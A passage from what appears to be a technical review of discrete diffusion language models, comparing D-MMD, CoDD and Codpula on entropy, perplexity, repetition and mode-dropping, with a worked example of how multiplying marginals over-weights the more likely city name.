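| D-MMD, top-p | 4 | 0.820 | 20.3 | 4.60 |
| Real text | – | 0 | 15.4 | 5.44 |

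With 16 steps, or 64 tokens per step, D-MMD beat its teacher on the gradient moment and lost little entropy. With four steps and top-p sampling, entropy fell to 4.60 and the gradient moment tripled, even though perplexity was still better than the teacher's. The 16-step samples still had local errors, such as "I just hope that he's ready come next in". An AR model scored 0.061 on the gradient moment, far better than D-MMD.

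### Represented dependence or lost variety?

A generator that never writes "New Angeles" may have learned which words belong together, or it may write "New York" every time. The probability a model gives to real text can distinguish these cases, because a model that never writes "Los Angeles" gives it a probability of zero. Accuracy on problems with a single answer can't distinguish them.

Coupling models do well on this test. Li and colleagues measured the average log-probability of real Wikipedia text with SEDD, an older diffusion model, and found that adding a coupling model raised it from about −14 to between −4 and −3. If these are nats per token, the original score is worse than the −10.8 from guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens, so the size of the gain may be misleading. However, CoDD also beat discrete copula diffusion by about one nat per token. Codpula gave real text a much higher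 probability than Dream did when most of a block was masked.

The consistency test for soft tokens can't rule out a loss of variety. If the reference contains two cities with equal probability, a model that always writes "New York" has a reverse divergence of only 0.69 nats. Any set of separate marginals that allows both cities also allows names that mix them, which makes the divergence infinite. With separate marginals, a model therefore gets the lowest possible score by dropping one city. Soft tokens may well have this effect, since every run starts from the same masks and favours the same city.

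The probability of real text under D-MMD is too hard to calculate. The gradient moment gives some evidence that the generated texts remain varied at 16 steps, because it compares sets of texts, while word entropy is measured within each text. Hoogeboom and colleagues point out that an older method, self-distillation through time, gains speed by dropping alternatives.

A model that represents dependence between tokens can still produce more repetitive text. When Dream continued Wikipedia passages in 64 steps, CoDD lowered generative perplexity from 4.66 to 4.15, but the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 40% to 43%. With 16 steps, the share rose from 71% to 75%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model producing more typical text, in which common phrases recur. Repetition also lowers perplexity, so the drop in perplexity is weak evidence of better text.

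Another reason for the loss may be that CoDD's formula counts the same information twice. Suppose the true probabilities are 80% for New York and 20% for Los Angeles, the marginals are exact, and the coupling model treats the two names equally. The product gives New York $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ and Los Angeles $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, which become 94% and 6% after rescaling. New York's share is too high because both words in each name carry the same information about the city. Codpula with gates can avoid this because it rescales the network's token scores within each hidden state and uses the gates to set the probabilities of the states.
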